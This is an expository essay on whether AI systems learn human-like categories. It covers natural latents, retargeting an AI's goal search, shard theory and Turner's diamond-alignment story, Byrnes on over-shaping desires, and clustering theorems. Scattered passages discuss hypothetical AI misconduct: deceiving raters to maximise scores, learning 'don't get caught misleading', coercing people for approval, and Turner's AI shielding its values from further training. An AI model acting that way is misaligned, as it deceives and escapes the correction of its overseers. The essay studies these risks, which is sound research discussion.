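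A latent that satisfies both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas in equilibrium comes close to being one. Two chunks of the gas some distance apart have the same temperature, so measuring either one reveals it. Once the temperature is known, the motions of the molecules in one chunk give practically no information about those in the other.

The main theorem is that any latent that satisfies mediation determines any latent that satisfies redundancy. The exact version for two parts has a short proof. Suppose Bob's latent satisfies mediation and Alice's satisfies redundancy. Alice's latent is then a function of *X*₁ and also a function of *X*₂. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are independent, so these two functions are too. But the functions are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if they don't vary. Bob's latent therefore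 determines Alice's.

If both learners have natural latents, the theorem applies in each direction, so each latent determines the other. The two latents therefore contain the same information, even if the learners store it differently. Wentworth and Lorell also show that Alice's guarantee requires a natural latent. Bob could use *X*₁ itself as his latent, since fixing *X*₁ trivially makes it independent of *X*₂, or he could use *X*₂. For the guarantee to hold, Alice's latent must be a function of Bob's in both cases, so it must satisfy redundancy.

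They suggest two reasons why learners would tend to find natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains how the parts are related, which suits a learner that can store or transmit only a little. It is also the largest variable that each part reveals, which suits a learner that must work with some of its inputs missing. Both reasons are plausible, but the theorem doesn't prove that any particular training method will produce such a latent.

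#### How the theorem works with approximations

Real categories hardly ever satisfy the conditions exactly, so the theorem has an approximate form. Let ε_med be the information that the parts still share once the mediating latent is known, and ε_red the uncertainty about the redundant latent that remains after seeing one part. Given the mediating latent, the uncertainty about the redundant latent is at most ε_med + 2ε_red.

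Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with a coin whose unknown bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is the side that came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent once the bias is known, so the bias satisfies mediation exactly and ε_med is 0. The two medians nearly always agree. They are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half, and seeing the second batch leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the median of the first. It follows from the theorem that someone who knew the bias would have at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. The true figure is about 0.04 bits, so the limit is valid but somewhat loose.

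Suppose the perch in the bird example also measures wing length, which separates the two species exactly as well as weight does, and that weight and wing length are unrelated within each species. Species then satisfies mediation exactly, and either measurement alone leaves about 0.18 bits of uncertainty about it. A second learner might use a completely different latent, but if that latent satisfies mediation, it leaves at most 0.35 bits of uncertainty about the species. This is a poor guarantee, because a bird's species is only one bit of information. If each part had four independent measurements of this quality, the uncertainty from one part would fall to about 0.002 bits and the limit to about 0.004.

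More evidence on each side therefore brings the learners much closer together, which is why rich data might lead different systems to the same categories. For a die of unknown bias, Wentworth and Lorell similarly recommend treating 1,000 rolls as two batches of 500, which is likely to give a much better bound than treating them as 1,000 separate parts.

In real birds, though, large individuals tend to have longer wings than small ones of the same species. Species then fails mediation, because weight and wing length remain related even when the species is known. To fully explain the relation, a learner's latent would have to include something about body size as well as nearly enough information to work out the species. The theorem would then no longer imply that the learner's main category was the same as ours.

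### Gaps between the theorems and ordinary categories

The mathematics has improved since Wentworth's early work. One of his first results, the telephone theorem, concerns a chain of variables in which each affects only the next, like people passing on a whispered message. Information about the start of the chain can't increase along the way, so the amount left must eventually level off. Whatever remains in the limit passes from one link to the next without loss. But ordinary categories matter at moderate distances. The speed of a turning gear matters to somebody standing beside it but makes no detectable difference in another galaxy, so a theorem about infinite distance doesn't explain why people have a concept of the gear's speed. Another early result needed infinitely many variables, which made it hard to apply to a category such as windows.

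Other researchers reviewed this work in 2023 and raised these objections and several others. Wentworth accepted many of them. Natural latents largely solve the problem with infinite limits, because the approximate theorem applies to finite systems and bounds the error.

The difference between information and the form in which a system stores it has been harder to deal with. Suppose Alice stores a number and Bob stores it encrypted by a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Each value determines the other, so their latents are equivalent in information theory, but nobody could work out Alice's by looking at Bob's. An AI might likewise contain a category equivalent to a human one in a form that no engineer could recognise. Wentworth agreed with this objection in 2023, and *The Plan − 2025 Update* still lists the question of which representations are natural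 as unsolved.

The results also depend on how one divides the world into parts. Suppose two particles always stay close together, both to the left of a wall or both to the right. If the parts are the positions of the two particles, either one is enough to tell which side both are on, so "side" is redundant. A physicist could also describe the system by the particles' centre of mass and the gap between them. If the gap is independent of the centre of mass, these two quantities share no information and the redundancy disappears. Wentworth replied that physics gives strong reasons to prefer some divisions, because things mostly affect their immediate surroundings. This is reasonable for patches of gas, but physicists routinely use centres of mass, and the 2025 theorem assumes that both learners agree on the parts.

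Neither form of redundancy suits most everyday categories, as Wentworth has acknowledged. If the parts are atoms, "dog" fails the strict form, because no single atom in a dog shows that it belongs to one. The weaker form, which allows for one missing atom, is too lenient, because people can recognise a dog from a small fraction of it. Wentworth considered requiring that most random samples of, say, 2% of the atoms be enough to identify the category. But a code can spread a message over many variables so that any 2% of them reveal it while no single variable reveals anything, and the condition would not then have the consequences he wanted.

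None of these results shows that the world is full of small summaries. Wentworth sometimes wrote in his early work as if the theorems had nearly established this, and he later said he had claimed too much. One theorem assumes that a small summary exists and derives the mathematical form the data must then take, but does not explain why the summary exists. The natural abstraction hypothesis is a claim about the physical world and what learners do, so experiments have to settle it. Measurements of agreement between separately trained networks are more direct evidence than any of the theorems.

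### Finding the category and making it the goal

If the hypothesis is true, designers could choose the right category deliberately instead of hoping that noisy feedback selects it. In *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), Wentworth proposes to study an AI's internal concepts, choose one or more that would make a good target, and then "retarget the search", which means finding the part of the system that looks for ways to achieve a goal and giving it a new goal written in the AI's own concepts. *Natural abstractions*, an entry in a survey of AI safety research, describes the last step as replacing whatever acts as the AI's utility function with a representation of its users' values. The update for 2025 keeps this plan without attaching a probability to it.

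Designers would need a theory of abstraction because they could easily look for the wrong thing inside a network. Researchers often assume that single neurons, or directions in the space of activations, represent concepts, but many of these units turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this shows that the researchers chose the wrong units, and that they should discover the right ones by studying the network and its environment. The network that predicted Othello moves is a small example, since its categories for the discs were not the ones researchers first looked for.

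Designers who find a natural category in the network would also have to establish that it refers to what they intended in the outside world. A direction labeled "wellbeing" might track something slightly different, and the label would make the error hard to notice. One commenter on natural latents noted that if "good" is a natural abstraction, "seems good but is actually bad" probably is too. Both concepts would help an AI predict people.

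#### How accurate the category has to be

Wentworth thinks the category can be inexact. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what it stood for once somebody optimises it. In the usual story, a Soviet factory judged on the number of nails it made produced tiny useless ones, then huge useless ones when planners judged it by weight. Wentworth argues that such failures come from measures that break down completely in some situations, and that small errors are harmless if they stay small everywhere.

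This follows from a simple inequality. Suppose that the learned score *c*(*x*) and the intended score *c*\*(*x*) never differ by more than ε. If *a* is the outcome with the highest learned score, then for any other outcome *b*,

*c*\*(*a*) ≥ *c*(*a*) − ε ≥ *c*(*b*) − ε ≥ *c*\*(*b*) − 2ε.

The system's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best available.

The theorems about natural latents provide a different kind of accuracy, with error averaged over the observations on which the learners agree. In the bird example, an average error of 0.004 bits would allow a learner to be completely uncertain about one bird in every 250. A system searching for the highest-scoring outcome might select those cases, or something like the three-kilogram goose. A natural latent would be safe as a goal only if it remained accurate for outcomes that the AI itself brings about, which is an additional assumption.

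Wentworth uses an example from information theory to argue that some concepts do hold up under such pressure. Suppose engineers design a device so that the radio signal it leaks has no correlation with its internal signals. A clever spy could still extract secrets using more complicated statistical relations. If the leaked signal instead has zero mutual information with the internal ones, the spy can learn nothing from it, because mutual information covers every possible statistical relation. Wentworth wants equally robust definitions for the concepts that matter in AI safety. The example shows that such definitions can exist, but it concerns a value-free category that people had already defined mathematically, and nobody has a comparable definition of wellbeing.

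#### Whether there is a search to retarget

The plan also assumes that the AI's goal is separate enough from the rest of the system to replace. Commenters on *The Plan − 2025 Update* doubted this. One asked how anyone could edit a person to spend the rest of their life trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics, since the person would eventually ask why they were still working on it. People's long-term aims depend on habits, principles, relationships and much else, and this commenter expected the aims of AI systems to be just as scattered.

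Another commenter pointed out that people can make good plans for goals they don't have. Someone who loves the sea can work out how to live as far from it as possible. This suggests that planning ability is at least partly separate from what a person wants, so engineers might be able to redirect it. The example is convincing for a short exercise, but it doesn't show whether a new goal would last through years of learning and reflection.

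Wentworth has also become more cautious about how far the theory has come. The 2025 update describes natural latents as a first foothold and says that his main effort has moved to finding the next one. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, he identifies the natural abstraction hypothesis as his main disagreement with Yudkowsky and writes that if natural abstraction basically fails, a 99% probability of doom seems reasonable to him.

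### Values and the things people care about

Wentworth later interpreted his 70% estimate more narrowly. *Alignment By Default* refers to a simple embedding of human values, but he came to describe the estimate as the chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things people care about are natural abstractions. He had by then raised it to at least 85%. He was less sure that human values are themselves a natural abstraction, and said that large differences between cultures were the main kind of reason to think they are not.

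Designers would have much more work left if they knew only that the weaker claim was true. Two people can disagree about whether a curfew is justified while meaning the same thing by "safety" and by "freedom to go out at night". Similarly, an AI might have simple representations of both, and of pain, friendship and fairness, without having any single representation of how much each should count. Designers could then write a goal in terms of these concepts, but they would still have to decide, without help from the natural abstractions, how to weigh them against each other and when one should give way.

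The weaker claim also has trouble with borderline cases of the things people care about. In everyday life, "living person" is a good candidate for a natural latent. Breathing, speech, movement and brain activity nearly always point to the same conclusion, as redundancy requires, so an observer could rely on almost any of them. That agreement broke down in Terri Schiavo's case, where a category based on it would be no more help than the labelled pictures from ancient Greece.

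## The view that a learned concept can guide an AI without a perfect boundary

People look after their friends without settling exactly what counts as friendship. Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, alignment researchers who have worked together on a theory of how values form, think a learned concept could similarly guide an AI without an exact boundary. Both are optimistic about how trained networks generalise. Turner also argues that a flawed concept can still lead to good results, provided the AI doesn't search for the flaws. If they are right, designers could make a good deal of progress without first deciding hard cases such as Terri Schiavo's.

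### Simple words that now work

*Magical Categories* mocks designers who expect "simple little words" to be enough to direct an AI. Yudkowsky compares them to someone hoping to build a chess program by training a neural network on winning and losing sequences of moves, which he treats as a mistaken idea from the 1950s. Sixteen years later, a reader noted in the comments that the idea had worked. Language models can learn chess from records of games, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, now uses a neural network.

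That reader thought the essay's main point survived, but Turner disagreed. He replied that the simple words do work, and that arguments based on the number of possible categories had turned out to be wrong, or at least irrelevant, because they give too little weight to a learner's inductive biases. He also asked a language model about the molecular smiley-faces, and it answered as a person would.

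Board games are an easy test because the rules determine who has won, so nobody's values affect the boundary of "winning". Language models are better evidence because they handle words such as "cruel" and "helpful" well in ordinary conversation. This doesn't refute the counting argument's arithmetic, but it shows that the biases of real networks often lead them to a category close to the one people meant.

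Similarly, Pope (2023) argues in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* that the huge variety of possible minds is misleading, because the intelligent systems people actually build are likely to come from a much smaller and less diverse range.

*Natural Categories Update* gives the example of textual inversion, which lets someone show an image generator a few pictures of an object or style and then ask for more of it. A few pictures would hardly be enough if the network didn't already have a similar category. One commenter objected that Yudkowsky's worry was about picking out real objects, so a picture of the object wouldn't count. A category for cats that includes photographs of cats is useful in an image generator but would be a serious fault in an AI whose goal was to look after cats.

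People still argue about what the success of current models shows. One article warned that many possible AIs would behave properly in training. In an online exchange about it, a critic objected that the number of possibilities proves little without an account of inductive bias, though a more sophisticated counting argument might succeed. Another participant compared training to the evolution of tigers. Deer and antelope can't easily tell orange from green, so natural selection produced a coat that hides tigers from them but happens to look bright orange to us. Training might likewise shape whatever developers measure and leave other features free to vary. This argument is better than counting because it predicts where the errors will be, but it needs evidence about which features of a model developers fail to measure.

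In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complain that the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, lacks such evidence and relies on vague theory, which it illustrates with parables and analogies.

### Knowing a category and caring about it

An AI can know exactly what people mean by a word without being inclined to act on it. Yudkowsky's defenders say this possibility was always his main concern, so a language model's grasp of human concepts is weak evidence against him. His critics point out that *Magical Categories* describes the real problem as one of communication, on the grounds that no training data can fully convey the boundary of a category such as "good".

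Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in the phrase "learning human values". It can mean training a recogniser to serve as the AI's goal, as Hibbard proposed. It can also mean learning what people value in order to predict them, which a powerful AI would do, but prediction alone would not make it care about those values. Yudkowsky's 2008 argument was about recognisers like Hibbard's. If networks now learn such categories much better than he expected, that part of his case is weaker, regardless of whether AI will care about human values.

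The language model's correct answer to Turner's question about smiley-faces shows what the model knows but reveals little about its motives. Another commenter replied that developers had trained the model to produce answers that human raters score highly, and that an AI seeking high scores would also give the right answer. Turner doubts that training with rewards usually produces a system that seeks reward, but one correct answer can't settle that question.

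Yudkowsky also argued in 2008 that an AI with bad goals might never form the right concept. It would study people to manage them, so it would group everything that wins their approval, including bribes and lies. It would have no reason to work out what they would want if they knew the truth, because that would not affect how they behaved. This argument is less convincing for a system that learns from human writing, because people often write about what they would have wanted had they known better.

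An AI's knowledge of human values can help designers only if the AI acquires it while they can still change its goals. One of Yudkowsky's defenders conceded that the systems of 2022 were surprisingly good with fuzzy human concepts, given how incompetent they still were at many other tasks. He doubted that they understood goodness, since even a very intelligent person can't foresee how human values would change on reflection. But he thought designers might be able to use a simpler concept, such as "being helpful", to supervise more capable systems.

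### The "faciest" face

Zack Davis notes in *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024) that image generators include nostrils when they draw faces, although no programmer tells them to. Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, used the example of faces to argue that networks might also learn human values without leaving out anything important. Soares suggested asking such a system for the "faciest" possible thing, and commenters argued about what this would mean.

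A face generator turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The numbers come from bell curves centred on zero, so their probability density is highest when they are all zero. One commenter set them all to zero in a generator called StyleGAN2-ADA and got an ordinary face.

Another way to look for the most face-like image is to take a classifier that scores how much a picture resembles a face, then keep adjusting the pixels to raise the score. An early technique called DeepDream worked similarly and produced nightmarish pictures. One commenter predicted that the highest-scoring "face" would look at least as strange, though he hadn't tried it.

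A goal-directed AI resembles the second procedure to the extent that it searches for outcomes with the highest score. The most probable essay is of little use to someone who wants an excellent one. According to one commenter, the most probable text would be a single word, or the same word repeated if one adjusted for length. An AI writing the essay needs a way to judge quality that remains reliable for essays unlike any it has seen scored.

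One of Grace's defenders replied that an AI could plan in the way that some image generators make pictures. These generators combine a model of realistic pictures with a classifier that steers them towards what the user asked for. A planner could combine a model of realistic plans with a judgement of their results, so that it would never consider the strangest plans. His opponent agreed that this would help, but said that it gives up some quality to keep the results typical. He predicted that a generator trained on every kind of image except faces would be very hard to steer towards a good face, and that an AI would have similar trouble with a task that nobody had ever done. The defender thought such a planner could learn from its own plans and gradually extend its range, as people do.

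Grace's example is good evidence that networks can learn complicated categories in full. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when something searches hard for the highest score, and Davis describes experiments that bear on this directly. Justin Gilmer and colleagues trained a network to tell which of two concentric spheres a point lay on, with radii of 1 and 1.3, in a space of many dimensions. The network made no mistakes on 10 million random points, yet its boundary was in the wrong place along most of its axes, so it would assign some points on each sphere to the other. A deliberate search could find these points, although random testing practically never did.

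Davis warns against using a function like this to drive an enormous search, but he is cautiously hopeful about fixing the problem. Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them, then looked for small changes that would still alter the classifiers' answers. These changes measured at most 30 on a scale where two typical photographs differ by about 130. They also altered what people saw when they looked at the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. The classifiers' boundaries had apparently moved much closer to human ones.

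This kind of training requires a limit on what the attacker can change and a correct label for every altered picture. One commenter on Davis's essay pointed out that neither would be available for a superintelligence, which could change almost anything about the world and might create situations that people themselves misjudge.

### Influences instead of a score to maximise

Turner thinks that searching for the highest score is the wrong model of valuing something. He describes a person's values as many small influences on decisions, which he calls "shards". Someone who likes candy might have a rule that makes them grab any they see. Another rule might set a goal of getting candy when their hunger is above 50 on some scale, their blood sugar is below 6 and candy seems obtainable. A third might make them salivate at the word "candy" when their hunger is above 20.

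If this person lost the third rule, or its threshold dropped to 14, they would still like and eat candy. The underlying concept has to be roughly right, because replacing "candy" with "flower" in every rule would produce someone who eats flowers. But two people with slightly different concepts of candy can both value it. Turner adds that the rules don't contain any quantity to maximise. The experience that made the relevant neurons fire most strongly would probably have little to do with getting candy.

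Turner also imagines a mother who wants her son to work hard at school. She could make him care about working hard, or about doing whatever she would rate as working hard. If he cares about her ratings, he will look for the plan that gets the highest rating, even if it works by deceiving her, so she needs to be able to correctly rate every plan he could think of. If he cares about working hard, deceiving her achieves nothing he wants.

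He sketches how an AI that values diamonds might plan along these lines. It starts with a plan to do nothing and predicts the result. It then thinks of five possible changes, predicts their results one at a time, and adopts the first change that its diamond shard rates as an improvement. It repeats this until it can't find anything better.

Suppose an AI that values diamonds thinks of simulating a deceptive superintelligence, which would then persuade it that the simulation produces endless diamonds. If the AI worked through this plan in detail, its shard (the learned part of it that favors diamonds) might give the plan the highest score the computer can store. But the AI must first decide whether to work through the plan. It predicts that it would be fooled and end up with few diamonds, so the shard might rate considering the plan at −1. The AI would then drop the plan, for the same reason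 that a person who values friends doesn't look for a way to be deluded about having them.

Turner accepts that any planner will sometimes choose a plan because it overrated that plan. This is the optimiser's curse, and it gets worse as the number of options grows. If all the plans are equally good and the errors in their ratings are independent and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, a planner will on average overrate the best-looking of three plans by about 0.85σ and the best-looking of a million by about 4.9σ. The errors could be far larger for plans designed to deceive, so it matters a great deal whether the AI tries to find such plans.

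#### Training an AI to value diamonds

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes how engineers might get a learned concept of diamonds to influence an AI's decisions. Turner chose diamonds to avoid the complexity of human values, and he doesn't count it as a failure in his scenario if the AI kills everyone.

The engineers start with a network that already has a concept of diamonds from its general training. They reward it for approaching a diamond and penalise it for approaching a sapphire, five chairs or a shiny white object put in the diamond's place. Few of the network's existing concepts would distinguish the rewarded cases from the penalised ones, so Turner expects it to learn something like "if a diamond is nearby, approach it". The more strongly a situation activates the concept, the more strongly the AI is drawn to that situation. This should lead it towards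 typical diamonds without anyone defining how pure a diamond must be.

The engineers then set harder tasks, such as mazes and chess games, each with a diamond at the end. Because the original concept keeps leading to reward, training keeps strengthening it, and stranger concepts are unlikely to replace it. Eventually the AI understands its own training well enough to protect its interest in diamonds from further change.

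Turner presents this as a plausible story and lists several open questions, including how to make sure that the diamond concept forms and how to keep it stable when the AI's understanding of itself changes. One commenter noted that the story depends heavily on a network's early learning continuing to shape its later learning, an effect he suspected would be much weaker in very large networks. Another critic expected the AI to become interested in related things instead, such as glittering objects or being close to diamonds. Turner replied that the AI might have these interests alongside its interest in diamonds, and agreed that one of the main ways the plan could fail was that the right influence might not form.

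#### Whether the search comes back

In Turner's account, the AI judges what counts as a mistake by its own values. One commenter objected that this leaves out the designer. If the AI's concept of a diamond differs from the designer's, the AI may find what it considers a brilliant new way of making diamonds, while the designer sees it as exploiting an error. Turner answered that having different values isn't the same as searching for the largest difference. A child who likes mocha isn't trying to get as far as possible from a parent who likes latte. This is a good reply when the difference is small and each can tolerate the other's choices. It is much less reassuring when a very powerful AI wants the same resources as people. Turner agrees that an AI that wanted paperclips would make plans that were systematically bad for us.

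The alignment researcher Rohin Shah questioned whether the distinction was real, because Turner's planner keeps changing its plan to get a higher rating from its diamond shard, which looks very much like maximising a score. Turner replied that the AI's history affects which plans it thinks of. A vegan and a businessman judge plans differently, but they also think of different plans, because each has spent years pursuing different things. An AI that had learned to get diamonds would have little practice at thinking up ways to trick its own evaluations. Turner admitted he was still somewhat confused about where to draw the line.

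Shah also asked why the mother in Turner's example would raise a son who values hard work. She might instead raise one who values difficult challenges, takes harder and harder courses, and gets worse and worse grades.

Another commenter thought that more capable agents would turn their influences back into explicit goals. He imagined the hard-working son moving to a tropical island, where an indulgent grandmother bakes him cakes and nobody makes him attend classes. The son's school habits no longer help, but he can notice that they were all aimed at working hard, adopt this as a conscious goal, and plan to avoid the new distractions. This makes him better at working hard, but it also gives him something to maximise. He might then take the goal to an extreme, as kind people sometimes do when they reduce their sympathies to a single principle.

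The diamond story ends similarly. As the AI improves itself, its shards combine in a way that removes conflicts between them, and it acquires a stable utility function that applies in every situation. Turner later added that the story wasn't meant to produce a pure maximiser of diamonds. But if the most capable version of the AI has combined its influences into a single function, it is hard to be confident that a concept will never have to withstand an intense search. The AI's self-knowledge would help it avoid plans it could recognise as deceptive, but it would have no reason to avoid a plan that only its designers considered a mistake.

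### Shaping an AI's desires too much or too little

Steven Byrnes's *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) examines when an AI should stop learning what to want. Byrnes considers a future AI that learns somewhat like a brain, with one process for learning about the world and another that uses rewards to update its desires. A person can learn that the capital of Uganda is Kampala without wanting anything new, whereas trying an enjoyable activity makes them want to do it again.

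The more the second process runs, the more closely the AI's desires match the reward, including any errors in it. For example, an AI rewarded for human approval might eventually kidnap people's families to force them to approve. An obvious remedy is to stop or limit the updates once the desires are good enough. Byrnes sees this idea in Wentworth's plan to give an AI a new goal written in its own concepts, and in Turner's story, where the AI itself prevents further changes. People do something similar when they avoid cigarettes because they don't want to start craving them.

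Stopping early helps only if the AI learns the right desire first. Byrnes doubts that the intended concept will always be simpler than its rivals, which was Wentworth's hope. For example, "don't mislead people" and "don't get caught misleading people" both require a model of what other people believe. He expects the AI to learn the second sooner, because people show annoyance when they catch somebody misleading them.

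Byrnes worries most about how a fixed concept would apply to new situations. Suppose engineers find the concept of "human flourishing" in an AI and make it the AI's strongest desire. The concept is a loose bundle of associations that normally go together, and some future technology might fit a few of them very well and the rest badly. A person unsure whether the result counted as flourishing would imagine it from several angles and notice how they felt about it. Byrnes argues that the concept seems more reliable than it is because people consult their moral reactions each time they apply it. An AI without those reactions might choose almost at random, or form a new concept that it didn't care about.

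This is a problem for Turner's view even if the AI never tries to fool itself, because it could sincerely apply its concept in cases where the concept gave no clear answer. Byrnes also doubts that natural abstractions would solve the problem, because judging a new technology requires judging the world that would exist after people had adopted it, and that world might have different natural abstractions from ours.

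Byrnes would like an AI to have some desires that resemble human virtues, such as honesty and helpfulness. He thinks it would also need desires about future outcomes to be useful. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he lists three possible failures he has thought about for a long time, one of which is that the desires about future outcomes would eventually crush the virtues.

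Current language models seem to be a counterexample to Byrnes's worry about new situations, since they can give sensible answers about whether some bizarre future would be good for people. He replies that these futures aren't really new to the models, because the internet is full of science fiction and people's reactions to it, whereas the modern world would have been truly new to an ancient Egyptian.

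A commenter on Byrnes's essay was less pessimistic. He thought models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus already reason in detail about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions picked up from human writing and later training. He also thought Byrnes gave too much credit to human instincts. For most of history, people lived alongside slaves and saw nothing wrong with it, until argument and cultural change altered how they felt. If people acquire much of their morality from culture, a system that learns from that culture might be able to extend it in a similar way. This is hard to test by asking a model questions, because any situation people can already describe and judge is likely to resemble something they have written about.

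## Whether clustering can be independent of anyone's purposes

Wentworth and Turner both rely on categories that a system forms before anyone gives it a goal. In the bird example, an algorithm found two groups of small birds without any labels. But somebody had decided to record the birds' weights and not their songs, to compare them in grams, and to look for two groups. If decisions like these settle the result, clustering still depends on human purposes, which enter earlier than they do in labelling and are harder to notice.

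### Why similarity needs a weighting of features

According to the ugly duckling theorem, which Satosi Watanabe derived in 1969, any two different objects are equally similar to a learner that treats all properties as equally important. A duckling then resembles a swan as much as two swans resemble each other.

Take four objects: two swans, a duckling and a brick. Each object either has a given property or lacks it, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible properties, if we identify each one by the set of objects that have it. The two swans share exactly four of these:

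- the property that only the two swans have
- the one that the swans and the duckling have
- the one that the swans and the brick have
- the one that all four objects have.

The first swan and the brick also share exactly four properties, because the second swan and the duckling can each have or lack a property that the pair shares, which gives 2 × 2 possibilities. With *n* objects, any pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² properties.

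Some of these properties look contrived, such as "is the first swan or the brick". Which properties are simple depends on the vocabulary one starts with, so counting only the simple ones would make the count depend on that vocabulary too.

| Object | White? | Bird? | Both white and a bird, or neither? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Grey duckling | No | Yes | No |
| White brick | Yes | No | No |

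If we record the first two properties, the swan differs from the duckling in one respect and from the brick in one. If we record the first and third instead, the swan differs from the duckling in two respects and from the brick in only one. Both records contain the same information, because in each case the two recorded properties determine the missing one.

Psychologists have made the same point with ordinary objects. If stripes are given enough weight, a zebra is more similar to a barber's pole than to a horse. A plum and a lawnmower share endlessly many properties, since both weigh less than 10,000 kilograms, less than 10,001, and so on.

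The theorem is closely related to Yudkowsky's counting argument and has the same limitation. It proves that a learner needs some weighting of features, but not that the weighting must come from anyone's values. It could also come from limited memory or the physics of a sense organ. Much of ours came from evolution, since people who failed to group a new tiger with earlier tigers were less likely to survive. Nobody chose that weighting, although it does serve the purpose of staying alive.

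### Kleinberg's theorem and the number of groups

A learner that can measure the distance between any two objects still needs a rule for turning distances into groups. Kleinberg (2002), in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering*, proved that no rule can satisfy three requirements that all seem reasonable:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying every distance by the same positive number doesn't change the groups, so it makes no difference whether one weighs birds in grams or ounces.
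- **Richness:** for every possible way of grouping the objects, there are some distances that would make the rule produce it.
- **Consistency:** if members of the same group move closer together and members of different groups move further apart, the groups stay the same.

Three birds are enough to show the conflict. By richness, some distances between the birds, say 4, 6 and 10 grams, make the rule put each bird in its own group, and others, say 1, 2 and 3 grams, make it put all three together. Multiplying the second set by 4 gives 4, 8 and 12, and by scale invariance the birds must still be together. But each of these distances is at least as large as its counterpart in the first set, so consistency requires the birds to stay separate. The argument works for any distances and any number of birds above one, because the second set can always be multiplied by a large enough number.

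Clustering methods used in practice each fail one of the requirements. A method that links any two birds whose weights differ by less than 3 grams depends on the unit of measurement, so it isn't scale-invariant. A method that merges the nearest groups until two remain can never produce three, so it lacks richness.

A third method links objects whose distance is at most half the largest distance in the data. *Kleinberg's Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* gives an example showing that this breaks consistency. If three points are all 1 unit apart, the method keeps them separate. If one pair then moves to 2 units apart, half the largest distance becomes 1, and the method joins all three. In each method the designer has supplied a number, whether 3 grams, two groups, or one half.

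Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), argue that Kleinberg's impossibility result is largely an artefact of how he set up the problem. They replace his rule that outputs one grouping with a measure that scores the strength of any proposed grouping, and they show that versions of his requirements for such measures are compatible. Under one of these requirements, making a grouping tighter and better separated must not lower its score, but another grouping's score may rise even more.

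That seems a better requirement than Kleinberg's consistency. *Clustering Redemption* describes a group whose members draw together into two tight subgroups. It may then be more natural to divide the data into one more group than before, which Kleinberg's consistency forbids.

Ben-David and Ackerman propose several measures that satisfy all their requirements, so a designer still has to choose one. The choice need not involve values. For example, a designer could fit one, two and three bell curves to the birds' weights and keep whichever number best predicts the weights of birds left out of the fitting. But this only settles how to group birds by weight, not why anyone should record their weight. Kleinberg's theorem also takes the distances as given.

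### Dolphins, fish and mammals

Davis has used dolphins to work out how much of a category depends on purposes. Dolphins are warm-blooded, breathe air and nurse their young, like other mammals. But as they adapted to life in water, they developed fins and a streamlined body, like fish. In *Reply to Nate Soares on Dolphins*, he argues that they belong to both clusters, because shared ancestry and shared habitat produce similarities in different features.

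He illustrates the idea with lists of four numbers. Suppose a dolphin is [1.1, 2.1, 9.1, 10.2], a typical fish [1, 2, 2, 1] and a typical mammal [8, 9, 9, 10]. The dolphin nearly matches the fish on the first two numbers and the mammal on the last two. If all four count equally, the squared distance is about 135 to the fish and 95 to the mammal, so the dolphin is grouped with the mammals. If squared differences in the first two numbers count double, the squared distances are about 135 and 190, and the dolphin is grouped with the fish.

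Both groupings support predictions. Someone who knows only that dolphins live in water can correctly guess that they have fins, but would be wrong to guess that they lay eggs, as about 97% of known fish species do. Everyday words don't always follow either grouping. The MIT Press Reader's *Are Whales Fish?* points out that a common dictionary definition of "whale" leaves out dolphins and porpoises, although these don't form a significant subgroup of the order they share with whales.

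#### Choosing what to predict and choosing the boundary

Davis accepts that purposes affect which features people pay attention to, but denies that purposes also let people choose the boundary freely. Once someone has decided what to predict and how much each kind of error matters, the data determine which boundary works best.

Suppose *x* is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 8, and someone wants to guess its size. Their best guess is 4.5, with an average squared error of 5.25. Learning whether *x* is odd or even provides one bit of information but reduces the error only to 5. Learning whether *x* is above or below 4.5 also provides one bit, and reduces the error to 1.25. "Small" and "large" are therefore better categories than "odd" and "even" for guessing size, but "odd" and "even" are perfect for finding out whether *x* children can split into pairs.

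Davis's larger example concerns a factory that sorts objects by colour, shape and metal content. Knowing which compact, natural group an object belongs to reduces the average squared error from 13.63 to 1.38. A set of categories with irregular boundaries reduces it only to 4.12. If nobody cares about colour, the error starts at 6.94, and the natural groups reduce it to 0.69, compared with 1.81 for the irregular categories. The natural groups do better for both purposes.

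He compares this with map-making. A political map can reasonably leave out mountains. It would be different to leave Everest off a map of mountains because the mapmaker's sister died climbing it.

This distinction is useful, but it concedes a lot to Yudkowsky. Davis says that the features people want to predict can be complicated, and that a mind with other values might have no reason to pick them out. Poisons form a compact group when chemicals are sorted by their effect on human health, but the group has a very irregular boundary when they are sorted by chemical structure. A learner that already knows to predict human health will find the category easily, but the instruction to predict human health supplies much of what it needs to do so.

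One commenter doubted that features and boundaries are separate. He imagined a "neural fireplace" that makes everyone in a house hallucinate a fire. Davis thought people could argue for calling it a fireplace if the experience was what mattered to them, but not because the manufacturer was a friend who would be sad if they didn't. The commenter replied that "things the manufacturer wants us to count as fireplaces" is also a feature that someone might care about.

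Davis answered that such a category is "thin", because it predicts almost nothing else. In his example, two-thirds of jobs have low pay and a modest title, and the rest have high pay and a grand title. A job's title then gives 0.918 bits of information about its pay, which is enough to determine it exactly. If employers give grand titles to half of the low-paid jobs, the figure falls to about 0.25 bits.

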